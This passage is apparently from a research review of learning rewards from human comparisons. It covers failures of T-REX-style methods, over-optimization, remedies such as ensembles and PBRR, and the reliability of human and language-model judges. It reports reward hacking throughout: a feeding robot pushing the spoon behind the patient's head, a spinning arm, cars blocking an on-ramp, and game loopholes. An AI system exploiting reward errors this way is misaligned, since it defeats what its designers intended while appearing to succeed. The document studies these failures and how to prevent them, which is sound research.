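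They gave reward learning much better conditions than T-REX had. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and recorded it with random actions mixed in at six levels, from none to all, so the data included expert attempts. The largest data set had 324 recordings and all 52,326 possible comparisons between them, each labeled using the true reward. They tested the learned reward on another 1,770 comparisons among 60 new recordings.

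| Task | Correct on test comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Reinforcement learning maximized the learned reward, but that reward scored the wrong behavior highest. On Reacher, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 on that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored only 3.4 on it. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

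The feeding robot shows how this happens. We can measure the spoon's position in centimeters along a line through the patient's mouth, with negative numbers in front of the face and positive numbers behind it. The true reward falls with distance from the mouth, so we can score a spoon 30 cm in front as −30, one at the mouth as 0 and one 20 cm behind it as −20. The learned reward followed the signed position instead, which gives −30, 0 and +20. The two rewards agree in front of the face, where the spoon was in nearly all the recordings. The learner moved the spoon to the mouth and then past it, behind the patient's head.

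On Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. In the recordings, faster joint movement was associated with slightly higher rewards, so the network learned a small positive weight on speed. The arm spun faster than in any recording, fast enough for the speed term to outweigh everything else. The same network correctly scored a recording of a folded arm below one of an arm reaching the target.

These learners failed because their behavior differed from what was recorded, not because they had to surpass the best recorded behavior, since the recordings included expert attempts. T-REX's learners face both difficulties because their data contain no expert attempts.

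### Why test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem

The test recordings came from the same expert with the same levels of noise, so the spoon was almost always in front of the face in them too. A reward based on signed position and one based on distance rank nearly all of those recordings in the same order, so both would pass. Accuracy is an average over typical behavior, so if a reward overrates one state in a thousand, hardly any test comparison will be affected. But reinforcement learning searches for the highest reward, and a learner that can reach that state may spend the whole attempt there.

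Tien and colleagues compared a small reward network with a larger one. They measured how far each was from the true reward using EPIC, a distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the states in the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but farther from it on the states the learner went on to visit (0.707 against 0.598). In another of their experiments, a reward with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behavior than one that had 98.5% accuracy and was trained on less data.

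More comparisons of the same kind helped only on the feeding task, where the success rate rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. The rate stayed at 10% or below on Reacher and at about 1% or below on itch scratching. The network's inputs mattered more. Reacher improved sharply when the researchers removed inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint speeds. This didn't help with feeding, because the true reward there depends on the spoon's position. Itch scratching improved only when they added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had happened.

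The feeding task also shows that such a reward can work. In a separate experiment, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when its reward network could observe the food. Without that information, success fell to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food. The 97% is far above the 60% in the table, so the result depends a good deal on the set-up. Feeding was also the only task on which larger reward networks steadily helped.

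HalfCheetah, where both T-REX and D-REX had done well, was a partial exception. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward again scored the policy trained on it above a better one trained on the true reward. With 7,140, it scored the two about equally, and with 52,326 it scored the better one higher. Tien and colleagues point out that the true reward on this task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input. Extending a trend works there because faster is always better, but it is wrong for the spoon, which should approach the mouth and then stop. This may be why T-REX did best on games of steady progress, such as Enduro and Breakout.

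### Training a second policy on the same reward

When a policy and a reward train together, as in the method of Christiano and colleagues, a good policy doesn't prove that the reward is good. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the final reward and training a new policy on it from scratch, as Ibarz and colleagues had done on Atari games.

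McKinney and colleagues ran the test on HalfCheetah and varied how long the first policy practiced between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More practice made the first policy better and the second policy worse. With 8 million total steps of practice, nearly all the compared clips showed good running, while with 1 million they ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that clips of mostly good running give the reward little guidance on clumsy behavior, which is where every new policy starts. This reverses T-REX's problem, because the reward has to score behavior worse than its training data rather than better.

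T-REX trains its policies from scratch on a frozen reward, so its results already test whether the reward holds up on better behavior than it was trained on. Its successes on seven of the eight Atari games are good evidence that it does.

A policy can also perform well when its learned reward is wrong. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained reward networks directly on the true reward of each step, which should be easier than learning from comparisons. In one small grid, an agent earned 1 point for covering a goal block. The network learned to output about 1 whenever no goal block was visible, which works because the agent hides the block by standing on it. In a second grid with two goal blocks, one was always visible, so the network's outputs were wrong. Policies trained on those outputs still did as well as policies trained on the true reward.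 The researchers write that learned rewards "can sometimes get lucky", and that the same reward would send the agent to an object that deleted the goals if the grid contained one.

### Optimizing too hard

A learned reward that works at first can stop working as the learner continues to optimize it. The learned return keeps rising while the true return levels off and then falls. Researchers call this *over-optimization*.

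Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the point of decline depends on the number of comparisons. They worked with language models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the true reward, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They measure how hard a learner has optimized by its *KL divergence* K, a standard measure of how far its choices have moved from those of the policy it started with. They prove that the learner's average gain in true reward is at most

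σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across possible answers, and p is the share of answers that suit a given question.

The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the learner can do no better than pick the best of those that suit the question. The best of n random draws from a bell curve is at most about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. If every answer suits every question, 66 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.1σ, and a hundred times as many allow at most 4.4σ, about 40% more. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting K grow only with the logarithm of M, because a learner that moves further risks exploiting errors in the reward.

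A formula of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments. But the proof assumes that comparisons carry no information about answers that nobody compared. T-REX assumes the opposite, that better behavior shares features with the ranked behavior, as a fast run does with a slow one. The limit therefore describes a learner that can't extrapolate at all. The good fit suggests that the language-model rewards in these tests behaved roughly that way, at least in how their gains grew with data, but it doesn't show how much a HalfCheetah policy could gain.

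Errors in a reward don't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned reward that equals the true reward plus a constant. It is wrong about every answer but ranks them correctly, so picking the highest-scoring answer is safe however many there are to choose from. The paper notes that other curves are possible, including steady improvement and an immediate decline. In a game, though, a constant bonus for every step favors long attempts, as the idle Beam Rider policy suggested.

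### Four remedies

Training on a wider range of behavior is the most direct way to address these failures. Even one low-ranked recording of a spoon behind a patient's head would be evidence against rewarding signed position. McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah results are consistent with this, since rewards trained on a wider range of running produced better new policies. It is harder to know in advance which contrast the data lacks.

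Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds with misleading cues. In one, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. If the agent always goes straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success, and the network may learn to reward standing still. To find recordings that separate such cues from the goal, they used a program that picks the recordings whose place in the ranking would most reduce its uncertainty about the reward. With the same number of comparisons, it averaged 17.7 on a grid with lava, against 8.7 for the standard method. It had the higher average on all six grids, though barely on two of them, and with five runs per grid the statistical evidence is weak. The program can pick only from existing recordings, so it can't find one that separates the cue from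 the goal if none exists.

**Ensembles** average several reward networks, as T-REX does for the simulated robots. The networks tend to disagree where the data provide little information, and averaging reduces the effect of scores that only one network gives. McKinney and colleagues tested this in a very small, simple world of two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in one of them. Some new policies got almost no reward with a single network, but with five networks every new policy did at least as well as the first policy.

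An ensemble can't help if all its networks make the same mistake. Five networks trained on samples of the feeding data could all learn the signed position, since it fits nearly every recording. They would then all give the highest reward to positions behind the head.

**Penalties** discourage the learner from straying into unfamiliar states. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish states in the comparison data from states the learner reached, and lowered the reward for states that looked unfamiliar. They tried four penalty strengths, and the policies got worse because the learner found states that the classifier also misjudged. They did not keep training the classifier as the learner changed, and they think other penalties might work.

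Penalties for straying from a trusted policy work better when that policy is already good, as is often the case with language models. When the learner is meant to outperform its demonstrator, a strong penalty keeps it close to the demonstrator's flawed behavior, and a weak one lets it exploit errors in the learned reward.

The evidence on **fresh comparisons** is mixed. They removed exploits in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. But when Tien and colleagues added comparisons of the learner's latest attempts for 50 rounds, the policies stayed poor even though test accuracy stayed high. They describe this experiment as preliminary. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that retraining a reward on new feedback slows over-optimization but helps less with each round.

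The strongest recent result for fresh comparisons comes from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025). Its method, PBRR, starts with a reward that a person wrote, such as the average speed of traffic on a highway, instead of learning one from scratch. A learner that optimized this reward used its self-driving cars to block the on-ramp, so that the cars already on the highway could drive at full speed.

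PBRR trains a policy on the current reward and has a judge compare its attempts with those of a *reference policy*, which can be mediocre. It then fits a correction to the reward, trains a new policy and repeats. One penalty keeps the correction near zero on pairs that the written reward already ranked correctly. On the other pairs, a second penalty pushes the correction to lower the worse attempt's score rather than raise the better one's, so that the reward doesn't encourage the reference policy's mistakes.

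Comparisons with a reference policy can guarantee that the learner does at least as well as that policy. Suppose the learner's policy is the same in two consecutive rounds. The judge has already compared its attempts with the reference policy's, and the corrected reward agrees with those judgments. Since the learner's policy is the best one under the corrected reward, the judge can't have favored the reference policy. The proof needs error-free judgments and comparisons of every possible attempt by the two policies, and it doesn't show that the learner does better than the reference policy.

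In practice PBRR did better than that. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it on highway traffic, insulin dosing, pandemic lockdowns and a toy gardening task, using simulated judges that followed the Bradley-Terry model. Its policies outperformed the reference policy on all four. On the first three, the reference policy was a clone, for example of lockdown strategies that governments had used. Two of the clones had learned from only a handful of demonstrations, which makes them easier to beat. A method that learned its reward from scratch, with an ensemble and fresh comparisons, was much less stable on three of the four tasks.

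The repaired rewards also passed most of McKinney and colleagues' test. New policies trained from random starts came close to the best possible performance on the traffic, insulin and lockdown tasks. Training them for longer than the repair had lasted did not harm the traffic policy and improved the lockdown policy, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. The researchers suggest training a new policy for only as many steps as the repair used. This is sensible, but it means the repaired insulin reward is reliable only up to a point, and a user without the true reward couldn't find that point.

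### A test that would settle it

An experimenter could fit a reward only to attempts below some performance level, freeze it, and train several new policies on it from random starts, continuing well after the learned return levels off. Measuring the true return throughout every run would show whether and when the reward stops holding up. The T-REX experiments came close, but the published scores cover only the best of three runs at the end of training.

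The same experiment could improve the extrapolation plots by adding the attempts of policies trained on the learned reward. If the reward is reliable, those points should stay on the rising line. For the Reacher arm, the spinning policy had a true return of −42.7, compared with −5.6 for the policy trained on the true reward, but a far higher predicted return. Its point would be at the upper left of the plot, far from the line.

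Outside a simulator there is no true return to plot, but the person who ranked the demonstrations can compare one attempt by the finished policy with the best demonstration. If they prefer the demonstration and the learned reward scores the policy's attempt higher, the reward has failed to extrapolate.

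## How much of the gain comes from the comparisons?

A learner can outscore its demonstrators for reasons unrelated to the ranking. In the T-REX and D-REX experiments, the researchers also rescaled the learned reward, chose which clips to pair, added a known penalty on some tasks and picked which training run to report. Each could account for part of the lead over the demonstrators.

### The constant that comparisons leave open

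Suppose a judge prefers clip A of a game to clip B, and both clips last four steps. A network gives A's steps rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 0, and B's steps 0, 0, 1 and −1. The returns are 2 and 0, so the Bradley-Terry model puts the probability of preferring A at 0.88. If the network adds 3 to every step, the returns become 14 and 12, and the probability is still 0.88. If it subtracts 3 from every step, they become −10 and −12, and the probability is again 0.88. For clips of L steps and any constant c,

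e^(R(A) + cL) / (e^(R(A) + cL) + e^(R(B) + cL)) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)),

because the factor e^(cL) cancels. No number of comparisons between clips of equal length can determine c.

The constant matters when the learner can affect how long an attempt lasts. With 3 added, the learner receives at least 2 points for every step in the example, so it gains by keeping the game going. With 3 subtracted, it loses at least 2 points per step, so it gains by losing all its lives quickly. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid in which the learner loses 1 point for each step on the way to a goal. If it earns 1 point per step instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever, yet comparisons of equal-length clips give the same results under both rewards.

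Every method therefore has to set the constant some other way. For T-REX's Atari games, Brown and colleagues passed the learned reward through a *sigmoid*, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), before giving it to the reinforcement learning algorithm. They did this to keep the rewards on a manageable scale, but a sigmoid's output is always between 0 and 1, so the agent receives a positive reward at every step. It receives 0.12 for a step that the network scores at −2 and 0.02 for one scored at −4. The rewards stop when the game ends, so surviving longer always adds to the total, whatever the ranking implied.

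The sigmoid can also reverse the order of two clips, because T-REX applies it only after fitting the reward. A clip with one step scored 8 and three scored 0 has a return of 8, and a clip with four steps scored 1 has a return of 4. After the sigmoid, the returns are 2.50 and 2.92.

Comparisons don't determine the constant term in a learned reward, so Christiano and colleagues shifted theirs to average zero. They also removed the early episode endings that make the constant matter. When a simulated robot fell over, the episode continued and the robot incurred a penalty, which the learner had to discover from the comparisons. In the Atari games, the learner received no signal when it lost a life or the game restarted.

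Knox and colleagues suggest fixing the reward at zero after an attempt ends and including some clips in which the attempt ends partway through. In their grid worlds, the standard formula did extremely badly without this step, with both simulated and human judges. They call the fix imperfect because it assumes that people place no value on the time after an attempt ends, which is wrong if a robot that finishes early can go on to another useful task.

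Knox and colleagues also propose a different model of the judge. Suppose two two-step clips in the grid both have a return of −2, but one moves toward the goal and the other moves away from it. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, although most people would prefer the first. Knox and colleagues assume instead that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which is how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. Changing the constant can change which actions are best, and therefore the judgments. They prove that unlimited judgments of this kind are enough to recover the best policies.

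### An agent that earns a point for every step

The D-REX Atari rewards went through the same sigmoid. Brown and colleagues worried that their learner might do well just by staying alive, so they trained an agent with the same set-up on a reward of +1 for every step, without demonstrations or rankings. The table compares its scores with those of D-REX and T-REX.

| Game | Best D-REX demonstration | +1 per step | D-REX | T-REX |
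|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 5,583.5 | 7,220.0 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 59 | 68.9 | 94.7 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 134 | 0 | 247.9 | 586.8 |
| Pong | 14 | −5.3 | −9.5 | −2.0 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 17,073.8 | 22,543.8 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 1 | 801.0 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 624 | 1,122.5 | 1,032.5 |

D-REX did better than the +1 agent in every game except Pong. The difference is clearest on Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can make the game last indefinitely by doing nothing, so a reward for survival gives no reason to play.

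But the +1 agent also beat the best demonstration on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert. Its gain over the average demonstration was about 75% of D-REX's on Q\*bert, 71% on Beam Rider, 57% on Breakout and 15% on Space Invaders. Beating the best demonstration in these games is therefore weak evidence that a learner has worked out the demonstrator's goal.

The +1 agent's scores don't depend on any demonstrations, so we can also compare them with T-REX's, which came from the same algorithm and the same amount of practice. T-REX's demonstrations were weaker, and the +1 agent outscored the best of them in five of the seven games, though only barely on Pong and Space Invaders. T-REX outscored the +1 agent, which knew nothing about the goal, in six games, and scored more than three times as much on Breakout. On Beam Rider, T-REX scored 2,248 points less than the +1 agent.

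The results with rankings by paid workers are consistent with this. On Beam Rider, the workers' choices matched the true scores for 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, yet T-REX scored 3,457 with their ranking and 3,336 with the perfect one. On Enduro, 59% of their choices were right, and T-REX scored 0.03 with their ranking and 587 with the perfect one. The content of the ranking seems to have mattered a great deal on Enduro and very little on Beam Rider.

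D-REX may also have succeeded on Enduro and Seaquest because the four idle runs that the researchers ranked last gave the learner an incentive not to idle, which the +1 agent lacked. Running D-REX without those runs would show how much of its lead came from the rankings by noise.

Longer survival can't explain the large gains that T-REX and D-REX made on HalfCheetah, because every attempt there has the same length and a constant reward per step doesn't affect which policy is best. These gains are the strongest evidence that the comparisons help.

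On Hopper, by contrast, an attempt ends when the robot falls, so a reward for every step favors staying upright. The same bias affects other imitation methods. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that a common form of GAIL's learned reward is always positive, so a learner can often solve a task even if the reward is inaccurate. This may partly explain why GAIL did so well on Hopper in the D-REX experiments.

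### The loophole in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while an enemy called Coily gives chase. The T-REX policy learned to lure Coily off the edge repeatedly. The learned reward had tracked the true score poorly on this game, so the policy's 32,346 points are not evidence that the reward extrapolated. T-REX scored even higher, 66,082, with the workers' less accurate ranking.

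D-REX's policy also exploited a loophole, and the +1 agent scored 17,074, which suggests that a policy can score highly on Q\*bert just by learning to keep the game going. Brown and colleagues leave Q\*bert out of their summary of the Atari results. Across the other six games, including its loss on Pong, D-REX's average gain over the best demonstration is 39%.

### Clips that always start later

In each pair of clips, T-REX never starts the better game's clip before the worse game's. This rule gives the network information that isn't in the ranking. Even if the ranking were shuffled at random, the clip labeled better would still start at the same time or later in every pair, so the network could reduce its loss by rewarding anything that appears late in a game, such as missing bricks in Breakout. Optimizing that reward would produce a decent Breakout player despite the random ranking.

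Some of the learned rewards seem to work this way. On Space Invaders, the network gave its highest reward to a screen with every alien destroyed and its lowest to the start of a game. On Breakout, the lowest-rated screen had no bricks missing. But on Seaquest, the lowest-rated screen showed an enemy about to hit the player's submarine. That can happen at any time, so that network had learned more than how far the game had progressed.

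Brown and colleagues report that the rule worked better than pairing clips at random, so it contributed something to the scores, but they don't say how much.

### Are these choices legitimate?

A *prior* is knowledge that a designer builds in before learning. The penalty on large joint forces in the T-REX robot experiments is a prior, and Brown and colleagues defend it as a standard safety measure for robots. The penalty alone produced no forward motion, but it could still have helped the robots move well once the learned reward made forward motion the goal. Christiano and colleagues removed the same kind of penalty from their tasks because a person watching a video can't see the forces, so the penalty doesn't represent what that person wants.

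Comparisons do not determine the constant, so a prior has to, and a preference for survival is sensible in most arcade games. Someone who only wants a good Breakout player need not care whether the skill came from the ranking or the sigmoid, but the difference matters when applying the method to a new task, where the prior may be wrong.

In the mug task, for example, the attempt ends when the mug lands in the box, and a faster placement is better. The time limit of 18.8 seconds allows 376 steps. Suppose the sigmoid gives the robot 0.5 per step for holding the mug over the box, and its maximum of 1 per step throughout a perfect placement that takes 8 seconds, or 160 steps. If later rewards count as much as early ones, hovering until time runs out earns 188 and the perfect placement earns 160. A learner could discover that hovering earns more even if the operators consistently ranked faster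 attempts higher.

Selecting the best of three training runs is harder to defend as a prior, because it uses the true reward. If the runs' scores follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The +1 agent had the same set-up as D-REX, so comparing those two is fairer than comparing either with the demonstrators. The main T-REX experiments also used the true reward to produce their perfect rankings.

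### When a reward of zero works as well

A similar problem appears in *offline* reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings without any practice. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) replaced the true rewards in 17 standard datasets with zeros or a constant. On 12 of them, this reduced performance little or not at all by the paper's measure. On a dataset of mediocre Hopper recordings, training with a constant reward scored 1,193, compared with 1,152 for the true reward.

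With a reward of zero, the algorithm that Shin and colleagues used becomes behavior cloning, so its score depends on how good the recordings are. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) reports that offline methods can do well even when trained with the true reward's sign reversed. These methods are pessimistic about anything missing from the recordings, which encourages the learner to stay close to recorded behavior for as long as possible.

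Comparisons made a clear difference in other collections. Shin and colleagues scaled their scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the true reward gets 100. In a small maze, a policy trained on a reward learned from randomly chosen comparisons, as in T-REX, scored 78, while the better of the two trivial rewards gave about 13. The maze recordings showed a ball moving between random locations, so copying them wouldn't take it to the place the judge wanted. On the mediocre Hopper recordings, by contrast, the learned reward gave 90 and the constant reward about 104. These offline results don't test T-REX's original experiments, but they weaken claims that a learned reward is good because an offline policy trained on it scores nearly as high as one trained on the true reward.

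### What a convincing test would include

Five controls would separate the effect of the comparisons from the alternatives:

1. **Trivial rewards.** Train the same learner on a constant reward, both positive and negative. The D-REX experiments include the positive one. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) goes further and tests each of its collections with zero, random and sign-reversed rewards, because a collection on which wrong rewards work well can't show which reward-learning method is better.
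2. **A shuffled ranking.** Keep the sigmoid, the clip rule and any penalties, but randomize the order of the demonstrations. Whatever gain remains doesn't come from the ranking. None of the Atari experiments above did this. The closest is a T-REX test on Hopper that swapped neighbors in the ranking, and the robot traveled less far as the errors increased.
3. **Attempts of fixed length.** The imitation documentation's *Limitations on Horizon Length*, guidance for users of a reward-learning software library, warns that the rule for ending an attempt can give away the goal. In some common test tasks, a learner only has to get the sign of the reward right. The library refuses by default to run several methods on tasks of varying length. Where the length has to vary, *DERAIL* (2020) offers a pair of tiny tasks, one that pays +1 per step and one that pays −1. A method with a built-in bias toward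 long attempts does well on the first and badly on the second.
4. **Removing priors one at a time.** Christiano and colleagues' tasks, without force penalties or early endings, come closest to this. For D-REX, it would mean leaving out the idle runs.
5. **Every training run.** Report the average and the spread over all runs, or pick the run by its learned return, which a user without the true reward could also do.

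## How good must the judge be?

Learning from rankings depends on people being able to judge attempts at a task better than they can perform it. An operator who needs sixteen seconds to put the mug in the box can still see that an eight-second attempt was faster. If people could judge only as well as they perform, a ranking would add little information to the recordings.

The quality of the attempts a judge must compare depends on the method. T-REX needs someone who can rank the demonstrations, so the judge never has to compare attempts better than the demonstrator's best. Methods that collect new comparisons as the learner improves require more of the judge, because once the learner outperforms its demonstrators, the judge must rank attempts better than any they made.

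### Two ways for a judge to fail

Suppose the operator sees no difference between placements that take less than six seconds, and so chooses at random between a five-second placement and a four-second one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an even split means equal returns, so the program fits the same return to both and the learner has no reason to speed up. Asking more questions about placements this fast doesn't help and may do harm, because a reward fitted only to slow recordings might have kept favoring speed below six seconds, and the new answers would remove that preference.

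Now suppose the operator values smooth movement at 3 extra points. The eight-second attempt earned a true return of 3 but was jerky, and the sixteen-second attempt earned 1 but was smooth. The operator therefore compares 3 with 4 and prefers the slower attempt with probability e^4 / (e^3 + e^4), or 73%. More comparisons like this would only reinforce the mistake in the learned reward, and the learner would become smooth but slow.

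Random mistakes do less damage. If a judge picks the faster attempt 65% of the time instead of 88%, the fitted returns differ by 0.62 instead of 2, but they are still in the right order because the judge picks the faster attempt more often than not.

### T-REX with mistakes in the ranking

Brown and colleagues tested how random ranking mistakes affect T-REX on the Hopper robot, using the nine worst attempts. They started from the true ranking, swapped neighboring attempts at random, and counted how many of the 36 pairs were still in the right order. Over nine runs at each noise level, T-REX performed fairly well until about 15% of the pairs (five or six) were wrong, and then declined gradually. These mistakes are mild because neighboring attempts tend to be similar in quality. A judge who prefers the wrong feature could make a larger mistake, such as putting the best attempt last.

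Brown and colleagues also had people rank the demonstrations. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, read a short description of each Atari game's goal, watched two of the 12 demonstrations side by side, and picked the better one or answered "Not Sure". Each pair received six answers, and the most common one became its label. The researchers dropped a pair if the top answers tied or if "Not Sure" won.

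| Game | Pairs kept, of 66 | Labels that were right | Best demonstration | T-REX, workers' labels | T-REX, true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 54 | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,457.2 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 59 | 88.1% | 32 | 253.2 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 58 | 58.6% | 84 | 0.03 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 58 | 77.6% | 13,235 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pong | 54 | 79.6% | −6 | −13.0 | −2.0 |
| Q\*bert | 58 | 75.9% | 800 | 66,082 | 32,345.8 |
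| Seaquest | 56 | 80.4% | 600 | 655.3 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | 59 | 84.7% | 600 | 1,005.3 | 1,032.5 |

The accuracy range of 63% to 88% in the paper's main text leaves out Enduro. T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, although only the Breakout labels had an error rate clearly below 15%. On Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders, where 80% to 88% of the labels were correct, T-REX scored within about 15% of what it scored with the true ranking.

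Label accuracy alone doesn't predict whether T-REX succeeds. It failed on Hero with 78% of the labels right, but it also failed there with a perfect ranking. It succeeded on Beam Rider with 63% right, probably because a reward for survival is enough to do well in that game. Enduro and Pong are the only games where T-REX seems to have lost its lead because of the workers' mistakes.

Brown and colleagues expected these workers to be worse judges than the demonstrators, since some may have clicked at random to finish quickly. But the workers' job was easy in one respect, because they watched only weak play. The experiment supports T-REX's assumption that people can rank poor attempts. It doesn't show that the same workers could rank the much better games T-REX went on to play.

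### What voting can fix

Taking the most common of several answers is a standard way to reduce mistakes. Suppose nine judges are each right 65% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when at least five of them are, which has probability

Σ C(9, k) × 0.65^k × 0.35^(9−k), for k from 5 to 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of nine. The sum is 0.828, so the group is right about 83% of the time. Three such judges would be right 72% of the time and 25 would be right 94% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows, provided that the judges vote independently and each is better than chance. If each judge is right only 45% of the time, voting makes things worse, and nine of them are right together 38% of the time.

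The result changes if the judges share a misconception. Suppose all nine believe that jerky movement means a bad attempt, and this makes them all wrong on the same 30% of pairs. To be right 65% of the time overall, each must be right on about 93% of the other pairs. The majority is then right on nearly all of those and wrong on the 30%, so it is right about 70% of the time, and even a thousand judges with the same belief would not get more than 70%.

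The T-REX workers may have had this problem. If we ignore "Not Sure" answers, six independent workers who were each right about 53% of the time would together reach Enduro's 59% accuracy. They would also split three against three on about 31% of the pairs, but Brown and colleagues dropped only 12%. "Not Sure" answers can break ties, so the gap is only weak evidence that the workers often chose the same wrong game.

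The evidence that judges' errors are correlated is much stronger for AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while about 0.02% would have been expected if their errors were independent.

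Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes,

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' mistakes. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. No number of additional judges with the same correlation could raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel did no better at the kind of judgment that reward learning uses, picking the better of two answers. It was right 92.7% of the time and its best member 95.5%, and the nine votes were worth about two. By Kohli's estimate, ten people carry between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, so people also share mistakes, but fewer.

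*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found something similar with ten openly available models, whose combined votes on pairs of answers were worth as much as 3.51 independent votes. Using models from different families did not remove the shared errors. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five models marked physics answers without seeing the solutions. On 13 questions, all five gave full marks to an answer that the human marker gave zero. These answers looked plausible but were often off by a factor of ten or missing a unit conversion, and none of the models redid the calculation.

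### Comparisons against ratings

One common argument for comparisons is that people give them more accurately than scores. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines whether comparisons have any other advantage. It considers a simple task in which the learner sees a situation, takes one action and receives one reward. The learner has to choose its actions using a fixed collection of human answers.

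In one model, a person who rates an action with true reward r gives the score h(r, ε), where ε is random noise. The average score h̄(r) rises with r, so people order the actions correctly on average, but the gaps between average scores can differ from the gaps between rewards. For example, if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the average score is r², two poor actions with rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 receive average scores of 0.01 and 0.04. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03, which makes it harder to detect through the noise.

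Ji and colleagues first assume that comparisons follow the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which has noise but no distortion. With n comparisons, the learner's shortfall from the best policy then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. With n distorted ratings, it can shrink as slowly as 1/n^(1/4). At these rates, halving the shortfall would take four times as many comparisons but sixteen times as many ratings.

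This gives comparisons an unfair advantage, because only the ratings are distorted. Ji and colleagues therefore also put the distorted reward h̄(r) into the Bradley-Terry formula, as if people had the same bias when they compare. For one situation with two actions, they prove that

n_rate / n_pref < 0.25σ²,

where n_rate and n_pref are the numbers of ratings and comparisons needed to find the better action with a given confidence, and σ is roughly the standard deviation of the noise in a rating. By this formula, ratings need fewer samples whenever σ is 2 or less. If the noise follows a bell curve, a direct calculation puts the limit at about 1 instead. Both limits are very loose, since the average scores themselves only run from 0 to 1.

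Suppose the average scores of the two actions are 0.5 and 0.6. A Bradley-Terry judge prefers the better one only 52.5% of the time, so it takes about 1,080 comparisons for the majority to be right with 95% confidence. If we instead collect ratings with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 100 are enough.

But the model assumes a very unreliable judge. With rewards between 0 and 1, its judge chooses the best action over the worst at most 73% of the time. If a person picked the better of the two actions in the example 58% of the time instead of 52.5%, about 100 comparisons would do as well as 100 ratings. The theorem shows only that comparisons have no built-in advantage, so ratings may not be better in practice. Any practical edge for comparisons has to come from people being more accurate when they compare, which Ji and colleagues think is the likely reason comparisons have succeeded.

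*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) offers some support for comparisons over ratings, from annotators who judged aesthetic quality both ways. Each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.777 to 0.923 when they compared items and at 0.714 to 0.870 when they rated them. They also used the rating scale very differently, with one giving the highest or lowest score to 10% of items and another to 81%. A comparison avoids this problem because each person judges both items by the same personal standard. However, the study measures agreement between annotators, who can agree while judging the wrong feature.

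### Judging stronger work

Most recent measurements of how well judges assess work of different quality use AI models as judges, because researchers can test them on thousands of problems with known answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and then mark one another's solutions as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B.

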